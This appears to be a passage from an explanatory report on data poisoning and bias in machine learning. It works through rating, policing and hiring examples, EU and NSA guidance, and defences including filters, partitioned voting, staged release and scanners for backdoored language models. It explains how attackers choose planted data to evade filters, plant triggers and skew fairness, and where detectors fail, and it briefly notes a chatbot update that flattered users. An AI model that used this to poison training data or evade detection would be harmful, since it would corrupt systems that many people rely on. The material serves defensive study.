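Only 169 of those 4,000 borrowers defaulted, so a model that predicted that everyone would repay would be right about 96% of the time and catch no defaulters. This helps explain how a lender can miss the problem. Scarone and Baeza-Yates found in *The Illusion of Improvement* (2026) that over repeated retraining with reject inference, accuracy rose while the models got worse at screening out defaulters. In their earlier study, *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), accuracy fell slightly and other standard measures improved while unfairness grew. A lender would be unwise to rely on any one of these measures as a warning.

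The direct way to find out whether rejected applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. In the later study, approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. If the lender in the example approved 30 beekeepers at random and three defaulted, its estimate of their default rate would fall to six in 40, or 15%, and it would start lending to them again.

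### An attack on the same records

An attacker can produce the same skew on purpose, because the training program applies the same update to a rating or a crime record regardless of why it was created. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot's improper answers, and some of those users were trying to get it to keep breaking its rules. They presumably wanted an answer and didn't care about future versions, but someone trying to corrupt the next version could have left identical praise.

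The urn example shows how an attack and a feedback loop can combine. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and the officer has divided 1,000 days equally between them, producing 50 records from each. Someone then files 400 fake records for A. The totals are now 450 for A and 50 for B, so the officer starts spending 90% of the time in A. The next 1,000 days yield about 90 genuine records from A and 10 from B, which brings the totals to 540 and 60 and leaves A's share at 90%. The genuine records preserve the attacker's effect without any further action by the attacker, whereas honest inputs gradually reduced it in the earlier example of a filter for abusive posts.

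Deleting the fake records would leave 140 genuine records from A and 60 from B, so A would still get 70% of the patrols. To return to an even split, the police would also have to weight each genuine record by where the officer was when it was made. Without an attacker, there would be no fake records to delete, and the police would have to rely on weighting alone.

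## How deliberate manipulation differs from bias

Manipulated and biased records can look identical, so the difference between them lies in how they got there.

The mixture formula for poisoned data can describe bias as well:

training data = (1 − s)T + sQ

T is the data as it ought to be, Q is the distorted data, and s is the distorted share. If an attacker planted Q, then s is the poison rate ε. (Bias can also consist of missing records, which fit this form less neatly.)

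When the distortion is bias, nobody picks Q for its effect on the model. An attacker picks Q by solving a problem:

choose Q within F to maximise A(θ(Q))

Here θ(Q) is the parameters that training produces from the mixture, A measures how well they serve the attacker, and F is the set of examples the attacker can get into the data. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) sets up an attack this way and lets F include any values within the range of the real data. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) narrows F to what the defender's anomaly filter accepts. If the defender tightens the filter, F shrinks and the attacker solves the problem again. In the hiring example, by contrast, the managers' prejudice stays the same whatever filter the firm installs.

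Feedback loops complicate this division. In the policing example, Q depended on the model, but this was not manipulation because nobody chose Q to serve a goal.

### What an attacker gains by choosing the data

The formula for the shift at a small poison rate is −εH⁻¹g, where the slope g is an average over the planted examples. Because an average can't exceed its largest member, an attacker who wants to move one particular output does best, in this approximation, to find the most effective example that F allows and repeat it. One of Mehrabi and colleagues' attacks is nearly this simple, planting many copies of only two examples. Biased data is seldom as efficient, because much of it has little effect or partly cancels out.

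Suppose most of a seller's buyers give four and five stars equally often, for an average of 4.5. Buyers in one region always give four, because they blame the seller for slow post. Their ratings have to make up 20% of the total to pull the average down to 4.4. An attacker who leaves one-star ratings can do the same with only 2.9%. If the marketplace starts discarding ratings below three stars, the attacker can switch to three stars and needs 6.7%. The filter doesn't remove any of the region's ratings.

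Suppose there is no filter, and the marketplace collects ten times as many ratings while the attacker adds none. The 29 one-star ratings are then among 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the average recovers to 4.49. The region still supplies a fifth of the ratings, so its effect on the average stays at 0.1 stars however many ratings the marketplace collects.

Testing the system on a random tenth of the ratings, set aside for that purpose, would reveal neither problem, because that tenth contains about the same proportion of false or slanted ratings as the rest. A prediction of 4.4 would look correct. Trusted testers who bought from the seller would expose the attack, but they would expose the regional bias only if they didn't share the region's habit.

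| | Manipulation | Bias | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data needed | Often small | Often large | Wrecking a whole model can take a lot of planted text, and a few unlucky records can mislead a model about a rare group |
| Where errors appear | Wherever the attacker wants them, such as one seller or one trigger | Across a group, region or subject | Attackers can target whole groups, and bias can affect a very narrow one |
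| Whether ordinary tests reveal it | Seldom for a backdoor or a narrow error | Seldom if the test data has the same bias | General damage lowers accuracy, and separate results for each group can expose bias if the labels are right |
| Whether more clean data helps | Often, by diluting the planted examples | Only if it supplies what was missing | Extra clean data barely weakens some backdoors, but more examples of a neglected group can cure its errors |
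| Who can repair it | The operator, by removing planted data and retraining | Whoever controls the labels, the sampling or the decisions behind them | The operator may not find the planted data, and can sometimes correct bias alone by changing a label |

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends adding enough non-malicious data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. This works for the seller's average. But extra clean data did little against the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' post-training experiment. Even when there are few poisoned examples, outnumbering them isn't enough if the clean data never contains the trigger.

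Manipulation and bias also differ in who must decide on the repair. A marketplace's engineers can delete false ratings on their own authority. The insurance claims used for the hospital product contained no false records to delete, and its maker had to decide what the scores should measure. In the hiring example, the managers would have to change how they judge applicants, or next year's records would repeat the problem.

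### Attacks that make a model unfair

An attacker can also try to cause the kind of error that bias usually produces. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from skewed credit decisions. Solans and colleagues add that a minority of respondents to an online survey could cause such errors if a developer trained a model on the survey answers.

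Solans and colleagues measured unfairness with a ratio:

D = (share of the disadvantaged group that gets the favourable outcome) / (share of the advantaged group that gets it)

If 30% of women and 50% of men get an interview, D, the ratio of the two rates, is 0.6. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

They then attacked models trained on the COMPAS records of 6,167 offenders. The planted records generally made a model wrongly favour more people in the advantaged group and wrongly reject more in the disadvantaged one, with a more modest loss of accuracy. An attack aimed only at accuracy did much less harm to fairness, and Mehrabi and colleagues found the same on three datasets. An attacker without access to the model could plan the attack on a substitute trained on similar data. But once planted records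 exceeded about 20%, this version became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy enough to reveal the attack. In tests on invented data, the harm was greatest where the two groups were already furthest apart, so existing bias can make an attack easier.

Mehrabi and colleagues also designed a subtler attack, in which each planted record resembles a real one from the same group but has the opposite label. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) reran it on COMPAS data with a simple weighted-sum model. The gap in error rates between men and women grew by 33.6 percentage points, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. With a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, the same attack slightly narrowed the gap.

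These figures come from a test with as many planted records as clean ones, far more than an ordinary user could supply. Chan and Tong's own attack, at the same rate, widened the gap by 16 to 83 points in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. They describe it as hard to notice if nobody monitors fairness, but it also lowered accuracy by 4 to 42 points. Accuracy fell 28 points on the weighted-sum model for COMPAS, a drop most developers would investigate.

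An attacker can produce a similar effect without changing any of a model's parameters. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) tested four language models that consulted documents containing planted text. The text made all four choose biased answers more often, including ChatGPT-4o-mini, which had been the fairest. All of these attacks took place in experiments, but they show that a system whose errors vary by sex or race may have been attacked.

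### Sincere campaigns, marketing and protest

The definition of data poisoning covers anyone who deliberately adds data to change what a system does, and some of these people can reasonably argue that they are doing nothing wrong.

Suppose 1,000 people bought a blender and 100 of them disliked it. If one buyer in 20 leaves a rating, about 45 ratings are good and five are bad. An angry buyer then persuades all 100 dissatisfied people to post, and the share of bad ratings rises from 10% to 69%. The campaign has deliberately created a sampling bias, because the ratings together misrepresent what buyers think even though each one is honest. A filter for fakes should remove none of them.

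A company that publishes a web page praising its product in the hope that chatbots will pick it up also technically meets the definition, as does a press office that writes with chatbots in mind. The "Summarize with AI" buttons went further because they contained an instruction hidden from the user. The concealment seems a better reason to object than the wish to influence chatbots.

Workers who coordinate changes to their own data are harder to judge. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, describe them with the same mixture formula as poisoning, but call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They have in mind freelancers and drivers whose pay and hours depend on a platform's algorithms. In their main example, a group of freelancers adds an inconspicuous mark to their résumés so that the platform's model learns to associate it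 with a desirable skill. If α is the share of people who take part, and the model fits its data perfectly, then

success rate ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × Δ × ξ

The success rate is how often the model assigns the skill to a résumé with the mark. ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark, and Δ, which is at most 1, is the largest lead any other label has over the desired one on those résumés. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 has the mark, a group that makes up 0.1% of everyone can count on a success rate of at least 90%. If one in 100 has it, the group may have to make up about 9% of everyone for the same guarantee. A rare trigger helps a backdoor in the same way.

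Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés, using 25,000 for training. When participants could both add a mark to the text and change the recorded skill, which served as the label, fewer than 125 altered résumés gave them nearly complete control over how the model labelled marked résumés. Real freelancers often can't choose the label. Participants who could only add the mark to résumés that already had the right label needed to alter about 10% of the résumés with that skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole set. Even then, the model included the skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first. Longer training made the model easier to steer.

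*Sync or Sink* (2025) cites documented cases of such campaigns among ride-hailing drivers, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes research on how groups could raise ride-hailing prices or get lesser-known musicians heard on streaming services. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) presents collective action as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices.

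Organisers face a free-rider problem that a lone attacker with many accounts doesn't, because people can get part of the benefit without contributing. Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that succeeded almost every time on its own could drop to a success rate of nearly 25% when another group was active. Outsiders may also lose, since an equally skilled freelancer who never heard of the campaign moves down the list if marked résumés move up.

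Artists who use Nightshade alter only their own pictures, and developers who don't collect those pictures aren't harmed, but people who later use an affected image generator bear some of the damage. Hardt and colleagues list an earlier tool, Fawkes, among the socially beneficial uses of such techniques. Fawkes alters photographs to protect people's privacy from models they never authorised. This is easier to defend as self-protection than an attempt to corrupt what a model draws for everyone.

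### Whether intent should be the test

Intent matters mainly because it helps predict what will happen next. An attacker who loses 100 accounts may buy 100 more and change the wording of the reviews. Sampling bias doesn't adapt in response to a correction, so a developer can expect the correction to last until circumstances change. Intent also matters for blame, so a marketplace ought to have evidence that a seller planted reviews on purpose before banning them for it.

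But intent can't be reliably inferred from the data. Motives are also often mixed, as with the users who praised a chatbot for breaking its rules. Wanting to change a model's behaviour is very common too, as developers do whenever they write examples of good answers for post-training. Solans and colleagues mention researchers who add "antidote" examples to make an unfair model fairer, in one case with the same kind of optimisation that Solans and colleagues use in their attack.

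Nor does intent track harm. Nobody meant the hospital product to put sicker patients behind healthier ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether someone chose the data for its effect on the model with whether they were wrong to do so. The first question is about how the data arose, and its answer should guide the choice of defence. The second depends on other things, such as deception, permission and who is harmed. On this view, the freelancers' marks and Nightshade's pictures are manipulation, whether or not they are justified, and the managers' prejudice is bias, although it was plainly wrong.

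### Diagnosing a sudden drop

A marketplace might rank sellers with a model that it retrains on customer reviews every Monday. If a lamp seller's score falls from 0.82 to 0.61 one Monday, a rival may have planted reviews, which would be deliberate manipulation. Or the marketplace may have started importing machine-translated reviews in which mild complaints sound harsh, which would be bias. Or the lamps may have got worse.

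A good start is to run last week's model on this week's reviews. If it also gives about 0.61, the seller's own reviews have changed and the score reflects that change. If it still gives 0.82, the model's parameters have changed, and the cause may be reviews of other sellers.

If most of the bad reviews came through the translation service, the cause may be bias, and other sellers with translated reviews should have dropped too. If only the lamp seller dropped, translation is a less likely explanation.

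The timing of a change is limited evidence of whether it was deliberate. The NSA advises that gradual changes more likely indicate drift, a natural change in the data over time, and that abrupt, dramatic ones more likely indicate an attack. But a model that retrains on Mondays can change only on Mondays, so even a slow trend may show up as a jump. A faulty batch of lamps would also produce a sudden wave of complaints, and the NSA's own examples of drift include an abrupt change, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. An attacker can also make a change gradual by planting only a few reviews a week.

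The accounts behind the criticism are usually more informative. Criticism of the lamps suggests an attack if it comes from new accounts that have bought nothing and post praise for one rival, but a real fault if it comes from customers with long histories, purchase records and returned lamps.

The marketplace can also test for a trigger if many of the bad reviews contain the same odd phrase. Staff can insert the phrase into favourable reviews of other sellers and check whether the scores fall more than they do with a similar phrase. If a meaningless phrase lowers every seller's score, someone has probably planted it. But a good model should lower lamp sellers' scores for the word "flickers", so that fall would not suggest manipulation.

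Finally, staff can retrain the model without the suspect reviews. Suppose there are 40 of them, and removing them brings the score back to 0.80. Staff should then remove 40 of the seller's other reviews at random and retrain, repeating this several times, because retraining can shift scores by itself. If those runs give 0.60 to 0.63, the suspect reviews almost certainly caused the drop. The test doesn't show why the reviews were written, because removing 40 honest complaints about a faulty batch would restore the score just as well. To distinguish manipulation from honest complaints, the marketplace needs evidence from outside the reviews, such as return rates or staff tests of lamps they have bought.

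Sometimes no check will show which explanation is right. The rival may have paid real customers with old accounts to buy the lamps and complain, or only encouraged dissatisfied customers to complain. The marketplace may not have kept the dates or account records, or the seller may have too few reviews for a clear result. There can also be more than one cause, as when a faulty batch leads to 10 complaints and a rival adds 30. A low rank also means fewer buyers and so fewer new reviews, so the drop lasts whatever caused it. The marketplace can give doubtful reviews less weight without determining who wrote them, but it should be slower to punish the rival, because someone else may have framed them.

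### How official texts divide the problem

The NSA's guidance covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. It lists statistical bias under maliciously modified data, alongside poisoning, missing dataset descriptions and accidental duplicates, though it notes that some data errors are unintentional. Its remedies separate attacks from bias more clearly than its headings do. The remedies for attacks include anomaly detection and secure training pipelines, while those for bias include regular audits and representative data.

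A reader who relied on the heading could easily choose the wrong remedy. The guidance recommends digital signatures, which show whether anyone has altered a record since it was signed. The hospital's cost records would have passed that check because they were accurate, even though cost was the wrong quantity to use. The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST covers only failures that involve an attacker.

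The European Union's AI Act deals with both problems in its rules for high-risk systems. Article 10, on data governance, requires developers to examine their training data for possible biases and take measures against them. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers attacks, including data poisoning. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as in the feedback loop from the policing example. This requirement applies whether or not anyone is attacking the system.

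Article 15 requires resilience against attacks by "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The test therefore depends on permission as well as purpose, which leaves the disputed cases unclear. A platform authorises its freelancers to edit their résumés and its customers to leave ratings, but the quoted words don't specify whether these users remain authorised when they do so to steer the model.

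Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, were due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both articles. The hiring model would therefore come under both articles in December 2027, but the marketplace's ranking of lamp sellers probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

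## Defences against manipulated data

A planted example changes a model only if it gets into the data, passes the filters and still has some effect during training. Developers can try to stop it at each of these points, and they can test the finished model for anything that got through.

### Records, hashes and snapshots

The NSA recommends keeping a ledger of where each item of data came from and how it has changed since. People can add signed entries, but nobody can alter an old one unnoticed. A ledger makes bad data much easier to clean up, though it doesn't keep it out. If the firm in the hiring example had recorded the sender of every application, its staff could use a single fake to trace the rival's other fakes and every version of the model that had trained on them. The rival could make this harder by sending each application from a different address.

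Hashes protect data that someone has already collected. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and altering a single pixel of an image produces a different code. The NSA advises the maintainers of image lists to publish a hash for each image, and developers to discard any download that doesn't match. If someone buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures, developers who check the hashes will discard the replacements. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed, so hashes don't help if the image was already malicious when the maintainers collected it. Developers also lose images that changed for innocent reasons, such as a website compressing its pictures.

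Ordinary web pages change all the time, so they have no original version to check against. The NSA suggests relying on agreement between websites instead, for example by using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. An attacker would then need to control many websites, but the Pravda network had more than 190.

Wikipedia's snapshots are vulnerable because an attacker can predict when the program will copy an article. The NSA proposes copying articles in random order, or freezing edits until editors have had time to review them. If the copying takes 24 hours and the order is random, an edit that survives for an hour has about a 4% chance of being copied, and one that survives for ten minutes less than 1%. The attacker can try again, but each attempt gives editors another chance to notice. Both measures rely on people recognising bad edits, and the NSA warns that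 subtle ones can look valid to a reviewer.

### Limits on accounts and comments

A service that learns from its users can make accounts expensive and limit how much each one contributes. Suppose an attack needs 200 false ratings. With a cap of five ratings per account, the attacker needs 40 accounts, each with its own phone number. At the $3 a month per number that Selvam and colleagues assumed, those accounts would cost about $120. With a cap of one, the cost rises to $600. This would stop a lone troll, but probably not a company with a product to sell. It also wouldn't stop someone who hijacks real accounts or persuades real users to take part, and the cap discards data from the most active honest users.

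Comments on web pages need separate treatment because most filters score a page as a whole. A 38-word comment under a 1,000-word article is less than 4% of the text, so it hardly affects the page's score. Graf and colleagues suggest having extraction programs separate comments from the article, then drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from successive crawls to flag new comments.

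Website owners can help by requiring people to log in, limiting how often they post and using moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. A few platforms such as WordPress run a large share of the pages with comments, so changes to those platforms would have a wide effect. Graf and colleagues did not test these measures. None of them would affect false text that attackers publish on their own sites.

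### Filtering before training

Outlier removal discards examples that look unlike the rest. It works well on crude attacks, such as ten values of 1,000 inserted among 990 values of 10. The NSA recommends repeating it before every round of training.

Another filter, called RONI ("reject on negative impact"), trains a model with and without a given example, tests both versions on trusted data, and rejects the example if including it lowers accuracy.

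The spam filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked shows how RONI works and where it fails. Take a small trusted sample of ten legitimate messages and ten spam messages, and a word that appears in one legitimate message and no spam. Its score is 0. After adding one attack email that contains a whole dictionary, the word appears in one of 11 spam messages, and its score, before SpamBayes adjusts for rare words, jumps to

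0.091 / (0.091 + 0.1) ≈ 0.48

The same thing happens to every other such word, so the filter starts treating legitimate mail as suspect and RONI rejects the attack email. This works only if the sample is small, because one dictionary email among 10,000 messages would raise the score of a word found in 4% of legitimate mail only from 0 to about 0.005.

RONI would probably miss the contractor's spam containing the names of a competitor's staff, because those names don't appear in the trusted messages and so accuracy on those messages barely changes. It misses a backdoor for the same reason if the trusted data doesn't contain the trigger. RONI also needs at least one extra round of training for each example or batch it checks. This takes little computation for a spam filter but far too much for every document in a language model's pretraining data.

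### Planted examples that look normal

An attacker who knows the filter can choose examples that pass it, as Mehrabi and colleagues did in their attacks. Often this takes no special skill. The hiring rival's applications were hopeless, but so are many real ones. The attack worked because the certificate appeared on many weak applications, and a filter that examines one application at a time can't detect that pattern.

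Planted text can be more fluent than genuine text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) compared 300 genuine user posts with 300 posts to which the researchers had added planted text. None of the three detectors they tried separated the groups well. The planted text was more fluent, so a filter that discards awkward writing would have removed genuine posts and kept the planted ones. The experiment concerned text that AI research assistants retrieve from the web, but a training filter that relies on fluency would have the same weakness.

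Defenders may be unable to filter out an attack even when they know exactly how it works. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 data-level defences against poisoned post-training data, and the attack survived all of them, including some designed with full knowledge of the method. In most of the tests, the poisoned data made up the whole dataset.

### Trimmed averages

Training methods can also limit the damage from examples that pass the filters. The simplest way is to ignore extreme values when averaging. In the earlier example, ten planted values of 1,000 raised the average of 990 genuine ones from 10 to 19.9. If the genuine values were spread evenly between 0 and 20, dropping the ten highest and ten lowest values before averaging would give 10.1.

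The trim must remove at least as many values as the attacker plants. With 20 planted values and the same trim, ten of them remain and the average is 20.1. An attacker can also plant values inside the normal range. Ten planted values of 20 raise the trimmed average by only about 0.1, but that may be enough for an attacker who needs only a small change or can add many more values.

Developers can also trim extreme values when updating a model's parameters. For each parameter, the training program works out the change that each example would produce, discards the largest and smallest changes, and averages the rest. This can stop a rare trigger from having any effect, but it can also stop the model from learning genuine rare words. If a word occurs in ten of 10,000 examples, only those ten would change the parameters specific to it, and trimming 1% at each end can discard all ten changes.

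### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a mathematical guarantee that limits the effect of each planted training example. The method divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example's own content decides which part it goes into, so adding an example doesn't move any of the others. A planted example can therefore affect only one model and change at most one vote.

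Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. Each planted example can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After 19 planted examples the vote is still at least 51 to 49, so the answer can't change, whatever the examples contain. After 20 it could be a tie. In general,

number of planted examples tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

rounded down, and one fewer if the division is exact and the system breaks ties in favour of the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so the same vote is safe against only nine alterations.

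This falls far short of the 250 planted documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To guarantee that 250 planted examples could not change an answer, a developer would need about 500 models that all agreed, or about 1,250 that split 70 to 30. Each of those 1,250 models would train on less than a thousandth of the data.

The guarantee may understate the protection, because it assumes that a single planted example can corrupt a model completely. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to create their backdoor. If each model needed 250, an attacker would have to plant more than 5,000 documents to corrupt the 21 models needed to overturn a vote of 70 to 30. This is an extrapolation, since Levine and Feizi tested small image classifiers, not models that write text.

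Their results show that the computation required rises quickly when a task is hard. The table gives the number of planted images that the vote could tolerate for at least half of the test images, and the total time needed to train all the models on a single graphics processor.

| Task | Models | Accuracy with no attack | Planted images tolerated | Combined training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
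| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

Adding models usually strengthens the guarantee, as long as each one has enough data to be accurate. With 250 models, each learned from about 200 photographs and was right only 35% of the time, so the votes were too scattered to guarantee much. Developers can train the models in parallel, but every model has to process each new input, so an ensemble of 100 models takes about 100 times as much computation to run as one model of the same size.

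Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images but use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version classified 89.0% of the photographs correctly and tolerated 392 changed labels for at least half of the photographs. It would suit a service whose users can rate items but not create them.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does nothing unless the attacker has planted data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence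 if its unproven conjecture is right and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

The NSA also recommends ensembles, reasoning that malicious data may affect only some of the models. That holds only if the models learn from different data, since one planted example can affect every model trained on the same file.

### Defences for continuous updates

A system that learns from inputs one at a time has to accept or reject each one as it arrives. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied when standard filters can protect such a system. They used a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, like the hiring model. The attacker knew the filter's rule and the whole stream of data, and could insert a limited number of examples anywhere in the stream to move the weights to a chosen target.

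The weakest filter rejected any example whose values were too large overall. This limits how far one example can move the weights but not the direction, so the attacker can send many small examples that all push the same way. Wang and colleagues prove that this always works, and that getting ten times closer to the target takes only a fixed number of extra examples. A tighter limit increases that number but also rejects more genuine data.

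The strongest was the slab filter, which gives each example x with label y the score

score = |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the positive and negative examples in a trusted starting set, and μ_y is the average for the label of the example being scored. The score measures how far the example lies from μ_y in the direction that separates the two classes, and the filter rejects any example whose score is above a threshold. If the threshold is tight enough, every accepted example pushes the weights the same way along that direction, so an attacker can't reverse the weights with any number of examples.

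In tests on four datasets, the slab filter could block such attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. But it protects in only one direction, so it doesn't rule out smaller errors in other directions. It also needs starting data that the attacker has never touched.

Wang and colleagues then tested the filters against a more realistic attacker, who couldn't see future data and controlled 10% of the stream, at random positions. The slab filter again did best. Error was usually lowest when a filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, because stricter settings removed too much of the data the classifier needed.

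The difficulty of the task also mattered. Attacks did least harm to a classifier that diagnosed breast cancer from nine measurements, and most harm to one that judged film reviews described by 100 numbers. Two invented cases show why. If every clean example contains everything the classifier needs to know, an attacker who adds one planted example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. If there are instead 10,000 separate facts to learn and each clean example teaches only one, planted examples can make the classifier forget many facts at once, which it must then relearn one at a time. The same attacker can then almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

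These findings apply to simple classifiers. Wang and colleagues left neural networks, targeted errors and backdoors for later research. They cite a 2018 study by Koh and colleagues in which attacks broke several filters of this kind when the learner trained on all its data at once.

### Testing, staged release and rollback

Some planted data will get past any screening, so the NSA advises testing a model again whenever it takes in new data or user feedback. Suppose an email company retrains its spam filter every Monday. It could also leave out the most recent week of mail and user reports, which would give staff time to find and ban fake accounts before the filter learns from them. However, the filter would learn about new kinds of spam a week late, and an attacker willing to wait out the delay could still influence it.

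The company can then test the new version on a fixed set of messages that trusted staff have labelled and that users can't add to. The set has to be large, because chance variation in a small one could hide a real drop in accuracy. At 95% accuracy, chance typically moves the result by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 messages and about 0.2 points with 10,000.

The company should compare the new version with last week's and also with one from months ago. If it accepts any weekly drop of less than 0.5 points, an attacker who lowers accuracy by 0.3 points a week will pass every weekly test and lower it by six points in 20 weeks. The company also needs to add messages to the fixed test set occasionally as ordinary mail changes, and testing on that set won't reveal an attack on one company's bid unless the set contains similar messages.

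A staged release gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, about ten people in a trial of 10,000 should experience it. The trial has to measure the fault itself, unlike OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update, which measured approval.

If something still goes wrong, the company can restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did. That version should predate the planted data, and a ledger of data sources makes it much easier to identify. Restoring the old parameters leaves the false reports in the log, so the company also has to delete them or the fault will return after the next Monday's training. In an assistant with persistent memory, false notes would also remain after the rollback.

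### Finding backdoors in a finished model

Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor if nobody enters the trigger. Malware scanners don't reveal it either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that these scanners can find malicious code hidden in a model's files, but a learned backdoor exists only in the parameters.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that searches for the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise their planted examples, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and samples what the model writes next under 510 different settings. It collects recurring fragments and tests each as a possible trigger. In a poisoned model, a real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual, and the rest of the prompt has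 unusually weak internal links to the trigger. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It didn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, and all had learned their backdoors in post-training.

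The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would pass the same test about a quarter of the time. On a public site that hosts thousands of models, if one in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten clean models for every poisoned one. The scanner also needs access to the model's files, so a customer who can only send messages to a chatbot can't use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but their final check uses one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, so other behaviours would need their own measures.

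A larger test gave less encouraging results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the model's parameters and knew what kind of behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean model for comparison and did not know the trigger. Automated searches for text that produced the bad behaviour never found the planted trigger, but instead found general ways to get around the model's safeguards.

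Trying candidates one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 fragments of text into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the fragments by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, they had put the real trigger on the list, which a defender couldn't do. Longer triggers are also much harder to find this way, since 24,000 fragments make 576 million ordered pairs. Some backdoors in the collection had no trigger phrase and activated whenever a prompt discussed a particular person.

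Finding the general subject of a trigger may be enough, because it would tell a human investigator where to look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none set off the backdoor.

Developers can also monitor a model for backdoor activity while it is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. In controlled experiments, they scored activity just before the bad behaviour higher than ordinary activity more than 99% of the time, in some cases without any information about the trigger. Such a monitor could interrupt an attack, but it can't show that an untriggered model has no backdoor.

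### Removing backdoors

Removal is easier once the defender has found the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits a model so that it responds to a prompt containing the trigger as if the trigger were absent, but it assumes the defender knows both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it.

Other methods don't require the defender to know the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), the defender plants known backdoors to help remove the unknown ones. This reduced the average success rate of attacks to between 2.9% and 5.9% on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without lowering their scores on ordinary tasks. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found that different backdoors shared internal features in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which may explain why a general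 method can work. Suppressing these features made attacks less successful, and strengthening them produced the bad behaviour even without a trigger.

But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two ways to remove a backdoor from the part of a model that turns words into numbers, and found neither reliable. Only one of the models improved noticeably with both. The study's detectors also worked poorly on kinds of backdoor they weren't designed for.

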